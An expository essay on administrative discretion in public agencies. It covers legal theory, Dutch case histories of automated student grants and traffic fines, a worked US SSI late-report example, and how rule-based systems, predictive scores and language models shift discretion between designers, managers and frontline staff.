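# Human and machine discretion in public organisations, from senior authorities to frontline staff

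## What discretion is and who holds it in a public organisation

In public administration, officials have discretion when the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action, or to take none. A police officer uses discretion when she lets a speeding driver off with a warning, a tax office when it chooses which returns to audit, and a minister when he decides how strict a new regulation will be. Machines took over some of this work long ago. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, wrote in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that computers did most of the work on old-age and survivors' claims at the United States Social Security Administration, a remark that the sociologist Reiss (1970) highlighted in his review of the book. Software has since moved from calculation and record-keeping into scoring, drafting and recommending. To understand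 why an agency treated someone as it did, we now have to ask about the people who built the software as well as the official who signed the decision.

### Granted discretion and discretion that nobody planned

The definition above is Davis's. Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, quotes his wording, which says that an official has discretion when "the effective limits on his power leave him free" to choose, and doing nothing counts as one of the choices. The word "effective" separates this from the definition lawyers had usually given, which was legal authority to act on one's own considered judgement and conscience. Silkenat, writing as a law student a few years after Davis, compared the two definitions and thought that Davis's might better describe how much room American prosecutors really have. If a prosecutor quietly drops a charge that the statute obliges him to bring, and nobody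 can make him bring it, he has discretion on Davis's definition but not on the older one.

Some discretion does come from a deliberate grant. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, sorts such grants by the reason behind them. Legislators may expect cases so varied that no rule would give the right result often enough. They may think that officials will write better rules than they could, once those officials have worked through a long run of cases. Or they cannot agree among themselves, and pass the quarrel to an agency or a court as a compromise. (Schneider also describes the wise judge who decides without rules at all, with Solomon as the example, but thinks this foreign to Western law.)

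Much discretion has no such origin. When a statute contains a vague word, someone has to decide what it means. Someone must also establish the facts, which means deciding what evidence to look for and whom to believe. A superior who reads the file later can seldom gather that evidence again, so the first official's decision is often, in effect, final. Goldsmith and Yang (2024), in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, point out that frontline staff have had to decide on the spot, often without the data they needed or any means of checking whether the decision complied with the norms. Even strict procedures constrain officials less when nobody checks that they are followed. Schneider cites a field study in which police officers released about half of the people they suspected of crimes. That figure gives an idea of how much discretion the officers had, but not of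 whether they used it badly.

Davis thought that agencies had more discretion than they needed. He wanted to abolish the unnecessary part and control the rest through rules, open procedures and review by superiors. Remington (1969), another reviewer, explains that the aim was to find the best point for each kind of decision on a scale from fixed rules to complete freedom. Reiss doubted that rules would control discretion as well as Davis expected. Davis had praised the federal tax regulations, which filled more than four thousand double-column pages, as an admirable body of law. Reiss replied that discretion grows with the amount of detail. An official with so many rules can often choose which one to apply. Reiss also complained that Davis offered no before-and-after evidence that tighter rules led to fairer results. Reiss had no such evidence for the opposite view either, and treated the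 question as one for research.

### Weak and strong discretion

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, distinguished weak from strong discretion in a 1967 essay. An official has weak discretion when a standard binds him but he needs judgement to apply it, and strong discretion when no standard from the authority above him applies to the point in question. MIT OpenCourseWare's summary gives Dworkin's example of a sergeant. A sergeant ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers has weak discretion, because he has to judge who they are and can get it wrong. He has strong discretion if he is ordered only to pick five men. He may still choose foolishly or unfairly, but any five men would satisfy the order.

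Dworkin also used "weak" for the discretion to make a decision that no other official can reverse. A baseball umpire's call at second base is final in this sense, even though the rules define exactly when a runner is out. Christie compares this with what Maurice Rosenberg, writing about trial judges, described as a right to be wrong. In a 1961 college football game, the officials mistakenly gave Notre Dame another attempt at a kick after time had run out. The kick succeeded, and Notre Dame's 17–15 win over Syracuse stood. Christie concedes that there is little practical difference between a free choice and a mistake that nobody can undo. But people can still call the mistake wrong, which at least gives them a reason to ask for an appeal.

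A rule can leave officials to decide whether its condition is met, which consequence follows, or both. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a by-law on fruit sellers under which a local health authority that finds rotten fruit must close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper, whichever is best. Officials must judge whether the fruit is rotten, because no law defines "rotten", and then choose among the three consequences. An agency could automate either decision and leave the other to a person.

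### One late report, from the legislature to the caseworker

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a United States benefit for people with little income who are 65 or older, blind or disabled. Suppose a claimant starts a part-time job on 28 March, gets her first wages on 4 April and tells the agency on 2 May. The caseworker who opens her file sees the word "late" on the screen. The claimant and the office's working arrangements are imaginary, but the legal rules in this example are SSI's own.

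Congress made the largest choices when it decided what the benefit is for, who can have it, and that recipients should lose money for reporting changes late. The Social Security Administration's *Assessing Penalties* (2024), part of its staff manual, explains that the Social Security Act requires a penalty when a recipient fails to report in time a change that adversely affects the benefit, unless she has good cause. The agency, whose head has roughly the role of a minister in other countries, turned this into regulations. Under *Penalty period*, a report is late if it arrives more than ten days after the end of the month in which the event happened. Under *Penalty Deductions*, the event must also reduce, suspend or end the benefit, and the claimant must have accepted a payment for the penalty period. According to the Social Security Administration's *No penalty deduction if you have good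 cause for failure to report*, she has good cause if she was "without fault" or if her failure was not wilful, which covers a person who did not fully know that she had to report.

A later Congress can rewrite all of this. Voters can replace the members of Congress, though Schneider says that representatives receive very obscure instructions through elections. Courts can hold the agency to the Act. Christie quotes Justice Marshall, who argued in a dissent that even "full power and authority" to make rules does not let the agency adopt procedures inconsistent with the statute.

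Senior officials then divide up staff and money. They might put fifty people on matching wages against tax records and five on hearing excuses, or the reverse. They might pursue every late report or only those that led to large overpayments. When the statute does not specify which breaches to pursue first, their discretion comes close to Dworkin's strong kind. Reiss observes that modern agencies, including the tax service that Davis admired, invariably ration enforcement in this way. The head of the agency can overrule such a plan, and Congress can cut or earmark the budget. The claimant can contest her own penalty, but she has much less chance of changing the decision to look at part-time workers first, and American courts may decline to review a choice where, in a phrase that Christie takes from the Supreme Court, there is "no law to apply".

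Managers in the local office set targets and approve exceptions. A target of twenty cases in an eight-hour day leaves 24 minutes for each, which may not be enough time to telephone an employer. If a manager insists on countersigning every excuse that a caseworker accepts, but none that she rejects, rejecting them is quicker. Both instructions affect how many claimants are excused for good cause, without changing what good cause means. Senior officials can reverse these instructions, and so can staff, up to a point. Schneider, writing about police departments, counts the discretion of individual officers among the main limits on their superiors' discretion.

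System designers, the programmers, legal analysts and data analysts who turn law and policy into software, have meanwhile decided what "income" and "late" mean in practice. Suppose the written rules do not settle whether the event is the first day of work or the first day of pay. If the designers choose the first day of work, the event happened in March, the report was due by 10 April, and the claimant was three weeks late. If they choose the first day of pay, the event happened in April, the report was due by 10 May, and she was early. The designers must also decide whether a refund of bus fares counts as income, and whether a report arrives when the letter reaches the post room or when someone enters it, which may be days later. Senior officials can order a different reading and a court can reject the one in use, but only if somebody notices it, and the caseworker may see only the word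 "late". Unlike the caseworker, the designers make their choice once for every claimant.

The caseworker has to decide whether the claimant has a good excuse. The claimant says she thought the employer would inform the agency. If that is true, she may not have had full knowledge of her duty, and the penalty should be dropped, so the caseworker largely has to decide whether to believe her. This is weak discretion, guided by a fairly definite standard. For a related scheme, in which beneficiaries file annual earnings reports, the Social Security Administration (2023) tells its staff to consider any physical, mental, educational or linguistic limitation and whether the agency misled the person. Staff may accept certain listed excuses only for a first violation. The scheme's regulation, *Good cause for failure to make required reports*, requires the agency to tell people about the good-cause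 provision and give them an opportunity to use it before it decides on a penalty. A person who then sends no evidence by the deadline may lose for that reason alone.

A supervisor, an appeal body or a court can overrule the caseworker, but they will mostly work from what she wrote down, and if the claimant does not appeal, nobody may review the decision. Hupe, in *Dimensions of Discretion*, holds that public policies get their final form at the caseworker's level, an idea that goes back to Michael Lipsky, who called such staff street-level bureaucrats. The agency may still ask a claimant with a good excuse to repay the excess benefit, and whether to waive that debt is a separate decision under separate rules.

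### The software that might handle the claim

A rule-based system, such as the program that compared 2 May with 10 April and displayed "late", applies if/then rules that people have written. A predictive score is a number that a program calculates from patterns in past cases to estimate the likelihood of an outcome in a new case, such as a claimant having more undeclared wages. An official still has to choose the score above which an investigator gets the file.

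A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. It could summarise the claimant's letter or draft the refusal. An AI agent can also act through other software, so it might look up the wage record, enter the penalty and send the letter. Covilla's definition of artificial intelligence, which follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers expert systems, machine learning and language models. A legal text with such a broad definition may therefore put the program that compares two dates in the same category as the one that writes letters, although they leave quite different choices to their designers.

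### Four parts of human control

People control a decision process of this sort when they set its goals, review its decisions in individual cases, can stop or change the system, and answer for the results. An agency can keep some of these forms of control and lose others, so each is worth checking separately.

Setting goals means deciding what the process is for and whether it is worse to penalise people who have a good excuse or to leave overpayments unrecovered. In the example, Congress and the head of the agency make these decisions. If they don't state how to weigh the two mistakes, the designers will decide it when they choose a date or a cut-off, perhaps without thinking of it as policy.

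A person reviewing a case needs the authority, time and information to change the outcome. The caseworker has the authority to accept an excuse. But if she cannot see which date the program used, she is reviewing only the excuse, not the finding of lateness, and with 24 minutes for the file she may not think to ask for the date.

The caseworker can cancel this claimant's penalty but cannot change the system, so the next person who starts work in late March will get the same mark on her file. Only managers or senior officials can order that the date be corrected for everybody, or that the program be switched off while somebody looks into it, and designers have to carry out the order.

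Christie ties discretion to accountability, whereas Dworkin tied it to the presence of standards. A man who marries against every criterion he ever announced to his friends may have chosen badly, but they cannot accuse him of abusing his discretion, because he does not answer to them. Officials, by contrast, answer to others. Goldsmith and Yang use the political scientist Mark Bovens's distinction between accountability as a virtue, meaning an official's own adherence to norms, and accountability as a mechanism, in which an official must explain and justify her conduct to a body that can impose consequences. They hope that software will strengthen both by giving staff quicker access to the rules and supervisors a better view of whether similar people get similar treatment, so that agencies could allow more discretion and still have more accountability. Their argument is conceptual and rests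 on a trade-off curve between discretion and accountability, which better information would push outwards. In the example of the date setting, however, the head of the agency answers to Congress for a setting that she has probably never seen, and the designers who chose it do not answer to the claimant at all.

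## Theories of how computers move discretion between levels

Long before agencies had computers, scholars disagreed about where in a hierarchy the important decisions happen. Later writers on software have mostly built on Max Weber, Herbert Simon or Michael Lipsky, each of whom looked for those decisions in a different place.

### Weber, Simon and Lipsky

The German sociologist Max Weber described an office in which trained officials apply general rules to files without regard to who the applicant is. Superiors make the rules and their subordinates carry them out much as a machine would, so discretion belongs at the top. Weber meant this as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model to compare real organisations with. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) points out that no real organisation fully matches the model.

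Simon, an American political scientist, argued that nobody can list every option and foresee every consequence, so people settle for an answer that is good enough. He later called this idea bounded rationality. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he argued that organisations cope by giving each member some of the premises of her decisions, such as which facts to accept and which goals to pursue. In his account, a person accepts authority when she lets someone else's decision guide her without examining its merits, and she does so only within a range she finds acceptable. He allowed that such authority could run sideways and upwards as well as down, which fits software fairly well. A benefits caseworker who reads "late" on her screen and considers the claimant's excuse without checking the dates has accepted a premise from a designer who is not her superior.

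Lipsky, an American political scientist writing in 1980, held that frontline staff make the decisions. They have too many cases and too little time, and their rules leave much unsettled, so they develop routines. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy. Suppose that everyone in a benefits office routinely rejects the excuse "I thought my employer would tell you", because accepting it means telephoning the employer. For that office's claimants, this is the policy on late reports, even if the staff manual contains a different one.

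### How the Dutch student grant lost its grant officers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, asked what happens to Lipsky's argument when the routines move into software. They wrote only about "decision-making factories", meaning large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and made no claim about teachers, nurses or judges. Their evidence comes from the histories of Dutch student grants and traffic fines, which Zouridis had already described at length in a book.

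For decades, officials at the State Student Grants Department decided who was gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship, and how much each student got. The ministry saw the money more as a favour than a right. Officials knew most of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. If the parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, an official estimated their income. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The main check on these decisions was that a superior had to sign them.

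The department mechanised its administration in the mid-1960s, at first mostly to store information and print the officials' decisions. Printing decisions required templates, which in turn required a fixed set of categories. Once staff were sorting applicants into categories, they could assess most of them by a standard method, so they knew exactly which facts to ask for. Automating each step created pressure to automate the step before it, and the growing number of applicants added to that pressure. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for the assessment, but in practice they could do little more than press a button to accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed.

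Parliament followed in 1986 with a new Student Finance Act that laid down the assessment in elaborate detail. The ministry's directorate became an independent agency, the Informatiseringsbank, where form processors replaced the grant officers. They typed in what students had written, and the program made and printed the decision. No official assessed the application unless the student lodged an objection. Ten years later the agency reorganised again. Students were complaining in large numbers, staff were working on something like a conveyor belt, and the same person could appear in several unconnected systems. Under the new arrangement, students increasingly entered their own data and the tax authorities and municipalities supplied more, so the agency needed fewer and fewer form processors.

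Parliament took some of the grant officer's discretion by writing the detailed Act, and the people who turned the Act into a program took some more. Some of it disappeared, so that no official could any longer refuse a student for arriving by car.

### Speeding fines and the missing road sign

Until 1990, Dutch law treated speeding as a criminal matter. A police officer could stop a driver and let him go with a reprimand. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver didn't pay, a public prosecutor reconsidered the case and could propose a higher amount, reduce it or drop the case. A subdistrict court could then consider it. The police and prosecutors computerised their records from the end of the 1970s, but in each case they still considered why the driver was speeding, whether he had done it before and whether he had put anyone in danger.

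In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences into administrative law and introduced a large information system at the same time. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and the Central Judicial Collection Agency's software sends out the fine. The fine for a given excess speed is fixed. Under the old system, the prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer allowed this and that the agency had no means of doing it. A driver who appeals to the prosecutor reaches a human being, but few drivers appeal. At first the penalty notices did not give the agency's telephone number.

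These two histories support slightly different conclusions about computers. At the grants department, computers had been reducing officials' discretion for about twenty years before Parliament wrote the result into law. In traffic enforcement, officials had used computers for a decade with little effect on their judgements, which mostly disappeared when the law changed. Parliament set the fixed fines, though software made it practical to send millions of them.

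### Street-level, screen-level and system-level agencies

Bovens and Zouridis derive three kinds of agency from these histories. The grants department was a street-level bureaucracy in the 1950s. By the 1980s it was a screen-level one, where staff handled cases through software that structured or proposed the decision. By 2002 it was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides routine cases and staff design, run and repair the system.

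| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| What computers do | Register data | Assess cases on a virtual assembly line | Carry out and control the process, and handle contact with citizens |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
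| Boundaries | Strict towards other organisations | Strict inside the agency and towards others | Fluid inside the agency and towards others |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying them out, and exchange between areas of law |

The word "none" in the last column is too strong even for their own cases. They expect system-level agencies to keep help-desk staff and lawyers who handle objections, and a lawyer who upholds an objection has taken part in an individual case.

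They do not expect every agency to develop in this way. A law with an if/then structure translates easily into a decision tree, whereas a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh does not. A legal culture that prizes certainty and equal treatment also helps, because its statutes tend to spell out criteria and exceptions. Inside the organisation, the change is easier when many people do similar work under one management. Even then, Bovens and Zouridis think it needs a coalition of legal experts and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency. Once an agency has installed a system, it comes under pressure to centralise, standardise its work and get more detailed rules, which makes the next system easier to build.

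This is plausible, but we can't tell which conditions were necessary from two agencies that both made most of the change. We would want to compare them with an agency that had the same kind of law and a similar caseload but stayed at street level. The article cites studies of similar changes elsewhere but doesn't use them to separate one condition from another.

### Designers as the new policy-makers

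The article's best-known claim is that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts have taken the place of Lipsky's frontline staff. They decide which definitions to use, what a vague term will mean and which systems to connect. In the student grant case, for example, the designers programmed the rules on travel expenses according to an interpretation that the administrative court later rejected. Until that ruling, their interpretation was the policy, in Lipsky's sense, for every student it affected.

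Bovens and Zouridis worry more about choices that are lawful but political than about misread statutes, which a court can correct. If an agency connects the tax system to the student-grant system, for instance, a single definition of income for both is more efficient, but somebody has to choose it. They wanted parliament to review how new rules would translate into software before the rules took effect, and an audit office or separate supervisor to inspect the systems afterwards. They also proposed that citizens be able to read the decision trees online and invoke hardship clauses when a rule produced an absurd result. The article reports no trial of any of these proposals. Bovens and Zouridis also note that the Netherlands never explicitly debated whether it wanted agencies of this kind, while ministers and members of parliament approved one regulation and one investment after another.

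Bovens and Zouridis see merit in automation. A program does not take into account whether the applicant came by car, as an official looking out of the window might, and they describe the system-level agency as the zenith of Weber's legal and rational authority. They cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules, fully supported them. Groothuis and Svensson also found that most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis report this in a footnote that deserves more attention, where they concede that the screen-level agency may be the worst of the three for the rule of law. An official who accepts or rejects a computer's proposal works in such an agency.

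### Child benefit and tax returns, eighteen years on

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to the argument using case studies van Eck carried out in 2015 and 2016. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and the population register passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank. The bank's software prepares an application for child benefit, which in standard cases the parents only have to check. In 2014 the software decided 77% of cases. Officials handled the rest, either because the software had flagged possible fraud or because the family's situation involved another country and the database lacked the information.

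The tax authorities receive about 11 million income tax returns a year, and software decides about 90% of them. Fraud-risk rules select the remaining 1.1 million or so for tax officials to judge, so people still exercise discretion over many individual cases. An official may have fairly wide discretion over these returns but no influence over the rules that select them.

A tax decision also fixes a person's official income, which other agencies then use for means-tested benefits. An error can therefore affect other agencies' decisions, and staff may find it hard to undo. In the systems van Eck studied, staff could not always delete a decision after withdrawing it, and had to attach a note that it was wrong. The decision rules were almost untraceable. The programs had grown over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the administrative process around them. This is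 a problem for the claim that designers now hold the discretion that officials used to have. A designer made the choice once, perhaps in the 1990s, but no one is exercising discretion over the rule today if it can no longer be found.

Zouridis and colleagues nevertheless believe that developers have gained power since 2002. The agency that collects traffic fines houses a small group of software developers in a separate building, where they devise improvements to propose to management. Data analysts look for patterns in the records, such as which debts are worth sending to a collector. A minister or top manager still has to approve each new application or link between systems, so formal authority remains at the top of the hierarchy, as in Weber's model. But Davis defines discretion by the effective limits on an official's power, and a manager who cannot assess the proposals she approves does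 not limit the developers very effectively.

It is less clear how often this happens. The chapter describes political control of IT as quite limited, based on a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into failed projects, but notes that nobody has systematically examined whether democratic checks on developers have become stricter. It calls for research on how developers and managers deal with each other. Its percentages come from documented cases, whereas the growing power of developers is largely inferred from how the work is organised. The chapter also claims that the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect the allocation of benefits. That can be true only where no official takes part, and a fraud-risk rule can reintroduce prejudice, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

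### Discretion that managers cannot see

Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who also studied two Dutch cases, disputed that frontline discretion had moved at all. They found that operational staff in system-level agencies still had freedom to interpret and choose, but that software concealed it. Zouridis and colleagues summarise the explanation: software replaced the conversations in which staff, legal advisers and managers used to discuss cases in person with work instructions and management reports. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, add that the monitoring system in Jorna and Wagenaar's study of subsidies recorded what staff had decided but not how much discretion they had used. For example, a manager could see that her office approved two hundred subsidies in both February and March without knowing that staff had begun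 to read one of the criteria more generously.

Jorna and Wagenaar's objection to the 2002 thesis is strong where staff enter the data, as in a subsidy office, and much weaker where the data arrive automatically, as in the collection of fines. Staff who have to interpret an applicant's situation and pick a code for it can steer the outcome, and fieldwork has found many such workarounds. Zouridis and colleagues accept that officials in complex areas of law still influence decisions through what they enter. But when a camera supplies a car's speed or an employer's payroll software supplies a salary, no frontline official handles the data before the decision.

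Pääkkönen and colleagues offer a more general account of where discretion survives. They take it from Michel Crozier, a French sociologist who studied a state-owned industrial monopoly. Its rules were supposed to cover everything, but the machines still broke down unpredictably, and only the maintenance workers could repair them. As long as these workers appeared to follow the rules, they could decide how and when to do the repairs, which gave them far more power than their rank suggested. Pääkkönen and colleagues likewise expect that the more an agency automates, the more its remaining discretion will gather at points of uncertainty, where the algorithm cannot produce a usable result without human judgement. Uncertainty here means that nobody can predict an event or calculate its probability, unlike a risk, which can be expressed as a percentage.

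One of their examples is a system in Los Angeles that used a survey to rank homeless people for housing. The ranking was automatic, but survey workers had to decide how to record what people told them. Different agencies judged the same applicants differently, partly because of the applicants' attitude. In American criminal courts, by contrast, the uncertainty was about how to use the result. Judges had no legal tradition to guide them on how much weight to give a predictive score, and they had the standing to criticise or ignore it.

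The essay is conceptual. It uses other researchers' cases, selected to show that people can make use of uncertainty in highly automated systems, so we cannot infer from them how often automation leaves people with this sort of power, or how much. The cases do suggest a useful correction to Bovens and Zouridis, who looked for the new policy-makers among designers and lawyers. A temporary survey worker who decides whether an answer counts as "yes" may matter just as much to the person who gave it.

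### Sorting tasks by complexity and uncertainty

In a theoretical 2019 article, Justin Bullock, an American scholar of public administration, starts from the premise that discretion depends on intelligence, which is limited in both people and machines and differs in kind between them. According to Université Laval's *L’intelligence artificielle dans l’administration publique*, a French summary of the article, he sorts tasks by complexity and uncertainty, which roughly mean how many things bear on the decision and how far anyone can know them in advance. Tasks low on both are the best candidates for AI, which might also treat people more equally than officials do, because officials have biases and make errors. Tasks high on both should stay with people. Running a library, detecting drivers who jump red lights and processing student loans are closer to the first group, while firefighting and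 police encounters with the public are closer to the second.

Student loans are on that list, but awarding a Dutch student grant in 1960 was neither simple nor certain, because an official had to judge talent and guess at a shopkeeper's income. The task became simple because the department standardised its questions and Parliament fixed the criteria. Almost any task will look suitable for automation once an agency has decided to ignore enough of the facts. The sorting is still useful for a task as it stands today, but it doesn't address whether the agency was right to simplify the task, and the decision to simplify may have been the more important one.

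Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, treats that as a constitutional question. He asks which decisions an agency may standardise and which must remain under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights. He favours AI that supports officials without displacing them. His test and Bullock's can give different answers when a case is simple but the outcome is unfair, as when a driver is fined for disobeying a road sign that was missing.

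### The "artificial discretion" framework

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, developed a fuller framework for managers. They use "artificial discretion" for AI that augments or automates the discretion of officials. They treat discretion here as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, so a program can perform artificial discretion whether or not it is free to choose in Davis's sense or can really exercise judgement.

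Bullock and Young, two of the three authors, explained the scheme in *Risk Management in the AI Era* (2020), a guide from IBM's research centre on government. They classify every task by its degree of discretion and its location, which may be the front line, the organisation as a whole or the wider institutional setting. On the front line, issuing a permit needs little discretion, placing a child in foster care needs a medium amount, and responding to an emergency needs a great deal. The examples for the organisation, from least to most discretion, are running the buildings, hiring staff and setting strategic goals. Those for the institution are statutory obligations, policy formulation and crisis management.

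Bullock and Young argue that the use of AI should depend more on how much discretion a task needs than on where in the organisation it is done. An agency can fully automate tasks that need little discretion. For tasks that need a moderate amount, AI should supply predictions or advice, and a person should decide. For tasks that need much discretion, AI should only gather data, simplify them and look for relationships. Rank is therefore a poor guide to which tasks a machine can take over. Executives have routine duties that a program could perform, and a frontline worker may meet a situation that no procedure covers. Managers should then judge each proposed use by its effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political legitimacy.

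The paper describes its three-way divisions as arbitrary and made for the sake of explanation, so it would be unfair to press it on why policy formulation needs only medium discretion. The middle category has a more serious difficulty, which the paper also raises. A tool meant to advise an official can effectively replace her if her superiors punish her for departing from its recommendations. Suppose a child-protection worker must write a two-page justification whenever she disagrees with a score, but nothing when she agrees. Her task still requires the same discretion, but the rule discourages her from using it. Because the framework classifies tasks, it would put her work in the same category before and after the rule was introduced.

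Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) combined these ideas with the theory of system-level bureaucracy and applied them to health insurance auditing and policing, chosen as strongly contrasting cases. They found that AI's effect on discretion was "nonlinear and nonmonotonic" across forms of bureaucracy, meaning that it does not steadily grow or shrink from street-level to system-level agencies. Two cases are enough to show that AI affects different agencies differently, but very few for establishing how the effect varies across the whole range. They also found that AI may speed up the move towards system-level bureaucracy, even in organisations that had resisted it. This finding is more favourable to Bovens and Zouridis, who had left policing open, among other fields.

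### Does AI redistribute discretion?

In 2014 Goldsmith and Crawford suggested that decisions based on data could improve public outcomes without weakening democratic control, an idea they called "accountable discretion". Goldsmith and Yang take up this idea in their 2026 paper and claim that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an institution, professional roles and citizens, rather than simply restricting or enlarging it. They present this as a way to resolve a long debate between "curtailment", the view that computers would take discretion away from frontline staff, and "enablement", the view that computers would help staff use it. In their account, machines take over routine work and officials spend more of their time on exceptions and supervision.

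Goldsmith and Yang call their paper primarily conceptual and use cases from other people's research as illustrations. Some of these cases add to the Dutch histories. In two Swedish municipalities, caseworkers helped IT staff adjust the rules of an automated system for social assistance when it misclassified applications. Civil servants in the Spanish region of Valencia gave similar feedback on a system that warns of irregularities in public purchasing. In both places, frontline or supervisory staff regained some of the influence that Bovens and Zouridis had assigned to designers. Discretion can also move upwards. Commanders in a Brazilian environmental police force could follow patrols in real time, and officers said they had begun to set priorities more by what the dashboards measured, such as the number of patrols, and less by their own reading of the situation.

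The term "redistribution" is a problem because it can fit almost any result. If caseworkers lose discretion, one can usually find a designer, a commander or a survey worker who seems to have gained some, and nobody in this literature measures whether the gain matches the loss. The total amount of discretion can also change, although the word suggests that it stays the same. When the Netherlands introduced fixed traffic fines, the prosecutor lost the power to reduce a fine when a road sign had been missing. Neither the designers of the new system nor the staff of the collection agency gained that power.

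## Arguments about whether a machine can exercise judgement

Whether a machine can exercise judgement, or can only carry out the judgements of the people who built it, depends partly on the kind of machine. A rule-based system, a predictive score and a language model would each deal differently with the claimant who started work on 28 March and reported it on 2 May.

### The late report in a rule-based system

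The rule-based program takes in a few coded fields, such as the date of the event, the date of the report and the payments the claimant accepted. It calculates the reporting deadline from the date of the event. If the report missed the deadline and the other conditions for a penalty hold, the program displays "late". The same entries always give the same answer, and anyone who can read the code can trace the answer back to the field that produced it.

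She explains in her letter that she thought her employer would tell the agency, but the letter has no effect because there is no field for it. The designers could add a code for this excuse and a rule that always accepts or always rejects it. They would then have decided in advance the case of everyone who gives the excuse, including a woman whose employer promised in writing to make the report and a man who invented the story.

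Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, gives an example of this problem. In 1960 the United States Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Many pilots over 60 had a far lower risk than many younger ones. Bell notes that a rule based on several health factors would have grounded fewer healthy pilots, though it would still have grounded some.

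### The late report in a predictive score

Suppose the agency has 50,000 closed files, each marked with whether the claimant had undeclared wages. Designers choose which facts from these files to use, and a training program adjusts the weight of each fact until the scores best fit the recorded outcomes. In a simple invented example, the total z starts at −3. The scoring program adds 0.9 if a claimant earns an hourly wage and 1.2 if she has reported late before, then turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The claimant earns an hourly wage and has never been late, so z is −2.1 and her score is about 11%. One earlier late report would raise it to about 29%, even if a program had wrongly marked that report late because it used the wrong date.

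People chose the outcome to predict, the files and the facts, but the program calculated the 0.9 from the files. The files reflect whom investigators checked. If they mostly checked hourly workers, and the agency marked unchecked files as clean, hourly pay will look riskier than it is. Bell stresses that learning programs find correlations their programmers did not see and cannot always explain, and gives the hypothetical example of a program that predicts which shoes people like from the fruit they buy for breakfast.

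The score also does not take the letter into account. It estimates how often people with the same recorded facts had undeclared wages, not whether this claimant did. Bell compares this with lawsuits over toxic chemicals. A study may show that a chemical makes illness more common among people exposed to it, but the court has to determine whether it made the plaintiff ill.

### Where to set the threshold

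An invented example shows the effect of the threshold, the score above which an investigator gets the file. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are irregular. At the middle threshold, the system flags 80% of the irregular claims (160) and 5% of the other 9,800 (490), so only about one in four of its 650 flags is right. It classifies 94.7% of all claims correctly, but a system that never flagged any claim would classify 98% correctly.

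| Threshold | Irregular claims flagged | Irregular claims missed | Other claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 100 | 98 | 51% |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| Low | 180 | 20 | 1,176 | 13% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 20 more irregular claims and wrongly puts 686 more people under suspicion. It is worthwhile only if missing an irregular claim is more than 34 times as bad as wrongly suspecting someone. The agency cannot work out that ratio from the files, because it depends on what a flag leads to and on how much the agency cares about each kind of mistake. A telephone call, for example, does much less harm than a stopped payment.

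In practice, the number of staff may determine which threshold is chosen. At 24 minutes a file, the middle threshold creates 260 hours of work and the low one about 542. A manager with 300 staff hours available will probably choose the middle one, and may never compare the two harms.

### The late report in a language model

A language model can take in the letter itself, the agency's instruction and any passages from the staff manual that somebody includes. The software splits the text into short pieces. The model calculates a probability for each piece that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the draft is complete. If the software picks partly at random, the same letter can produce different drafts on different days.

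The probabilities come from the model's training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a usual stage of this training, in which annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high rewards. The paper quotes the developer Anthropic, which largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. OpenAI selected annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. The agency makes further choices when it writes the instruction, since "Draft a refusal" and "list the reasons for and against good cause" will produce quite different letters.

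Bell thought machine learning unsuitable for resolving conflicting accounts of past events, because it was unclear what the data would be. A language model removes that obstacle because it can take in both accounts as text. But it has access only to its training, that text and any tools the agency connects to it, so its output about which account is more plausible is no substitute for checking the facts, for example by telephoning an employer.

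### Discretion wherever the rules run out

Kyoung-Cheol Kim, a scholar of public administration, argues in a post on the online forum LessWrong that every agent in an organisation, human or AI, can have discretion. He thinks that many AI researchers regard computers as value-neutral and discretion as a concern only for human bureaucrats. He reasons that organisations divide up work because no single decision-maker can process all the information at once. Each agent receives rules along with its task, but no rules cover every situation and the people at the top don't have time to fill every gap, so the agent has to make some decisions itself. This discretion would disappear only under complete control from above or if a single entity did everything itself, and Kim doubts that either is feasible.

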